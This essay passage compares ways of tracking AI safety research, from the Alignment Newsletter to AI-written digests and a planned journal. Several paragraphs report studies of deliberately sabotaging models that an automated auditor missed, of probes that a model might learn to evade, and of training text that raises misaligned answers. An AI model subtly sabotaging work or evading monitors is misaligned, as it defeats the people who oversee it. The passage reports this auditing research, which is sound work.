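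He does not seem to have planned the ending. In 2019 he had said that if he decided to stop, he would keep writing for another three months, provided most people still found the newsletter valuable, and use the time to work out what should happen to it. In 2022 there was a long gap, and then the last two issues came out in just over two weeks.

A larger team might have kept the newsletter going. When Shah had less time for it in 2019, he recruited contributors and the weekly schedule recovered. In 2022 he had a publisher to send the issues but little help writing them. More contributors might not have been enough, because Shah also had to review their summaries, and he may not have wanted to keep doing that once he was tired of the newsletter. The team would have needed another editor to continue without him.

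## How the contributor model compares with other ways of tracking the literature

Anyone who tracks a research literature has to decide who picks, reads, summarizes and judges the papers, what readers can look up later, and what happens when the main person stops. At the Alignment Newsletter, Shah did most of the picking, reading and judging, kept the results in a spreadsheet, and had no successor. Other people have divided the work differently, and those doing it today have much more to read than he did.

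### The volume of new papers

Monthly submissions to arXiv across all fields doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives these figures to explain why arXiv has limited how much each person can submit. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, more than one for every five submissions. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make research faster, and calls the limit a stopgap. Avasthi (2026) opposes the limit, arguing that the time human moderators have now determines how much science enters the record each month.

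Most of these papers have nothing to do with alignment. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, which is closer to the subject but still not a count of alignment research. Issue 28 of the newsletter, from 2018, listed 22 items. If each took five minutes, Shah would have needed just under two hours to decide what to do with them. With six times as many items, he would have needed roughly 11 hours. In 2019 he spent most of his time reading and little of it choosing, but growth on that scale would make choosing a large job too.

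### Choosing what to cover

Shah looked for ideas that might help an alignment researcher, while Larks, a forum writer who goes by that name, wanted to know which alignment organizations deserved donations. Larks's annual review summarized many papers from these organizations and compared their output with their budgets and their room for more funding. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah recommended the 2020 review to anyone thinking of donating and called it a "stark demonstration of how much work doesn't get covered in this newsletter".

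Because Larks started from organizations, the review picked up papers on other risks to humanity that Shah would not have covered. But this approach can easily miss researchers who belong to no such organization. Jess Riedel and colleagues also started from organizations for the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, a catalog of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution). They tried to include all the safety-motivated papers that organizations with a significant safety focus published between 2016 and 2020. A catalog can aim for completeness more easily than a newsletter because nobody has to write an opinion of each paper.

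Johannes Gasteiger has taken the opposite approach with a monthly blog called AI Safety at the Frontier. In *Paper Highlights September 24* (2024), Gasteiger said the selection included only papers, and no posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so that people who mainly followed the forum would hear about outside research. That is close to what respondents to Shah's 2021 survey said they valued most. By *Paper Highlights February 25* (2025), the blog's stated scope also mentioned frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The blog is still running. *Paper Highlights of October 2026* (Gasteiger, 2026), whose tagline describes the selection as "Obviously, subjective," covers topics including OpenAI's monitoring and datasets about misalignment.

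The selection is also very small. AI Safety at the Frontier's *Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) covers seven papers for the whole month, whereas issue 28 of the Alignment Newsletter had 11 summaries. Shah, too, had preferred to cover less when the literature grew. A short list saves readers' time but depends heavily on one person's taste, which may be influenced by where that person works. Gasteiger (2025) was working on alignment at Anthropic in late 2025, and five of the seven January papers have authors from Anthropic. This may only reflect how much Anthropic publishes, and one month is a small sample. Shah had the same difficulty with DeepMind in his last issue.

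Dan Hendrycks, one of Shah's first two contributors, runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that publishes a newsletter about AI and AI safety in general. CAIS tells readers that they need no technical background. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), for example, covers the US midterm elections and a dispute among safety advocates about strategy. An alignment researcher could read every issue and still miss most of the month's technical papers, so the newsletter is a poor replacement for Shah's. It could still interest those of his subscribers who had no visible connection to the field.

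### Reading and judging

Gasteiger's entries are explanations in Shah's sense, because they describe how the researchers got their results. In one of the January papers, researchers at Geodesic Research, Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere tested whether AI models behave badly partly because their training text includes so much about AI behaving badly. They trained several models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. According to AI Safety at the Frontier, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time in their tests, compared with 31% for the model trained without the text about AI. The figure fell to 9% when the researchers added invented documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the text, and rose to 51% when they added documents about badly behaved AI.

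The entry then lists the paper's limitations: the tests were multiple-choice, the models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. Gasteiger still considers the main finding well supported. In the Alignment Newsletter, a judgment like this would have appeared in a separate paragraph under the writer's name. Here it is not separated from the summary, so a reader cannot tell which limitations the researchers admitted and which Gasteiger noticed.

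A human editor can compare papers by reading them together, as Gasteiger did with the two main papers in the same issue. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each described a way to catch people using a model for harm. In both systems, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) screens everything using little compute, and a slower model that needs more compute checks only what the probe flags. Gasteiger points out that Anthropic's system evaluates the question and answer together, while DeepMind's evaluates only the question. Neither paper deals with a model that learns to evade the probe, which is the case an alignment researcher would worry about most. Shah's contributors picked articles one at a time, so this sort of comparison would usually have been left to him.

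When an organization writes the newsletter, readers also have to consider the organization's aims. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports on a public statement with more than 1,000 signatories about the risks Anthropic is taking, and discloses that CAIS led the statement. CAIS is independent of AI companies, as the commenter who proposed a funded organization in 2019 had wanted, but it takes sides in the debates it reports on.

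A planned journal for alignment research would have more in common with the contributor model than any of these. *An Alignment Journal*, an undated plan by Riedel and MacKinlay, proposes to pay reviewers and credit them by name, as Shah's newsletter did for its contributors. Each accepted paper would come with a "Reviewer Abstract", in which the reviewers say who the paper is for, what it mainly contributes, and what caveats apply. This combines the newsletter's summary and opinion with the question that ended each summary in its first issue, "Should you read it?" The plan does not mention the newsletter, so there is no reason to credit the newsletter with the idea.

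They want to start with foundational research, including the theory of agents and formal safety proofs. They think existing journals and conferences serve this work badly, in part because those venues lack suitable reviewers. Shah's newsletter had a similar gap in agent foundations. Paying and crediting reviewers might attract people who would not have written 20 summaries for the newsletter. But a journal can only review what authors submit, so researchers could not rely on it to learn what came out last week. If the reviewers write guides only for accepted papers, the guides will not cover widely discussed papers that the journal rejected or never received.

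### What AI can take over from contributors

*What Is Cas Reading?* is a digest that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compiles for the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. It comes out every morning and covers new papers and articles, as well as bills, lawsuits and policy updates. No human reviews it. At the top is a warning about possible errors and hallucinations (details the model has made up), with the instruction to "Always check the linked source before relying on anything here."

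Claude's ability to draft summaries is a strong argument against recruiting a team for the reasons Shah had in 2019. Claude can work through a backlog like his without anyone giving up their evenings. It can also cover the papers no volunteer wants to summarize, and nobody has to replace contributors who stop writing, as most of Shah's did. A reader who doesn't understand a summary can ask for one with simpler words or more mathematics, which no newsletter could offer each of its subscribers.

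Readers who follow the warning still have to open every paper that matters to them, so the digest works as what Shah called an advertisement and cannot safely replace reading the papers. The digest also gives no error rate, so readers can't tell whether to expect a mistake every day or one a month. An editor could check the summaries first but, as with summaries from the public, would have to read the papers to do so, and much of the work would move from writing to checking.

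AI Safety at the Frontier describes an experiment at Anthropic that gives some indication of what can go wrong. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work related to Anthropic, one blatantly and two subtly. They mixed these with two normal versions and asked an auditor to find the saboteurs. A person working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only the blatant one. It had produced transcripts that exposed the other two, but the overall scores and summaries obscured them, and the human auditor noticed them only by reading individual transcripts.

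Auditing a model is a different job from summarizing a paper, and Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so the result does not show how often current models misdescribe research. It does show that a model can write only accurate sentences and still omit the one detail that should have changed the reader's mind, an error that would be hard to notice in a digest. A model might well leave out limitations that appear only in a paper's appendix, for example. Human summarizers miss these as well, so a fair test would give people and models the same papers. Authors could mark the errors in summaries of their own papers, as they did informally for Shah, although they are less likely to object to a summary that makes their results sound too strong.

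### What contributors supplied besides labor

Even if AI summaries were perfectly accurate, the field might still need named people to judge papers. Shah considered the opinions very important, but respondents to his 2021 survey rated them slightly below the regular summaries, which are the part AI can most easily take over. Few people responded, but the survey doesn't support the idea that readers mainly wanted opinions.

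A better argument for signed opinions is that they make mistakes easier to spot. Regular readers of the Alignment Newsletter could learn that Shah was skeptical of certain approaches and take that into account. When he and Nicholas Joseph disagreed about economic growth, readers could see that the question was open. If most researchers instead get their summaries from the same one or two models, they may all pick up the same mistake, as in Shah's information cascade, without a second signed opinion to show that anyone disagrees. But a reader can ask a model for the best case against a paper, or put the same question to a different model. Whether people do this when they are short of time is an empirical question, and it probably matters more than whether the model can do it.

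The argument from expertise is strongest for someone like Hendrycks, who could compare a new paper on robustness with everything else published on the subject that year. A model can recall far more papers than any contributor, which weakens the argument, but an expert may also know about other groups' unpublished failures to reproduce a result. One could test the value of this expertise by asking specialists to rank a month's papers in their own field without seeing the model's ranking, then checking after a year or two which ranking better predicted the papers people used. The newsletter is weak evidence for the value of specialists because it had so few of them.

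Writing summaries may also have trained the contributors, because it requires finding the key insight, putting it in plain words, and having someone more experienced point out mistakes. Someone who reads Claude's summary gets none of this practice. Shah learned a lot from writing summaries at first and less over time, which suggests that the exercise helps beginners most. But he was an unusually committed reader, so his experience may not be typical. The best evidence about the contributors would be their own accounts, or a comparison of their later research with that of applicants who did not join. People can now get this practice without a newsletter by writing summaries and having an AI model criticize them.

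### What survives when someone stops

Shah's spreadsheet contains the Alignment Newsletter's summaries. In 2021, Ozzie Gooen made them easier to use with AI Safety Papers, an app for exploring the database that Riedel and colleagues had compiled. Shah told the newsletter's readers that he believed the app contained every article from the newsletter up to a certain date, along with the summaries, and that they might prefer it to his spreadsheet for searching past issues. The app did not update automatically, so someone had to keep adding new entries.

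| | What readers can look up | If the main person stops |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | A spreadsheet of every summary | Stopped in 2022 |
| Larks's review | One long post for each year | Needs a new author |
| AI Safety Papers | Papers and summaries in one app | Needs someone to add entries |
| Gasteiger's blog | Past issues | Needs a new author |
| CAIS newsletter | Past issues | Other staff can write it |
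| *What Is Cas Reading?* | Digests from the last 60 days | Needs someone to maintain the software |
| Alignment journal (planned) | Accepted papers and reviewers' guides | An editorial board takes charge |

Casper's digest keeps its entries for the shortest time, which matters less for AI summaries than it would have for Shah's. Anyone can generate a new summary of an old paper, probably with a better model, but not a record of what an expert thought when the paper came out, before later work showed who was right. Expert opinions are therefore worth keeping longer than summaries if the field wants to learn from its past judgments.

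CAIS has the best record of surviving staff changes. The forum listing for the *AI Safety Newsletter* credits early issues to Akash, Oliver Z, Dan H and aogara, but of these only Dan H (Hendrycks) appears in recent bylines. Alice Blair co-wrote *AISN #79*, which covered cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, in August 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), but she did not co-write the two November issues. Issue 86 came out exactly 14 weeks after issue 79, so the newsletter kept to one issue every two weeks, though it has not yet had to manage without Hendrycks.

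Expert opinions of technical papers are harder to hand over to another writer than news for a general audience, but it can be done. *Newsletters*, an Alignment Forum index page by Multicore and Shah, lists issue 8 of the more technical ML Safety Newsletter under Hendrycks and a co-author. Blair wrote issue 19 in March 2026. The same page lists paper roundups by Quintin Pope, who called the first two "week 1" and "week 2" and then switched to plain numbers, perhaps because a weekly roundup was too much for one person.

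The planned journal is the only one of these projects whose founders have written down what should happen if it fails. Riedel and MacKinlay promise that accepted papers will stay online whatever happens, and that an editorial board will take over decisions from them. They also intend to publish turnaround times and reviewers' workloads, and to continue only if the field responds well and the board still thinks the journal does enough good. Shah promised in 2019 to settle the newsletter's future before stopping, but this did not lead to a handover. A board has a better chance of arranging one, provided its members have the time and the journal's donors keep paying.
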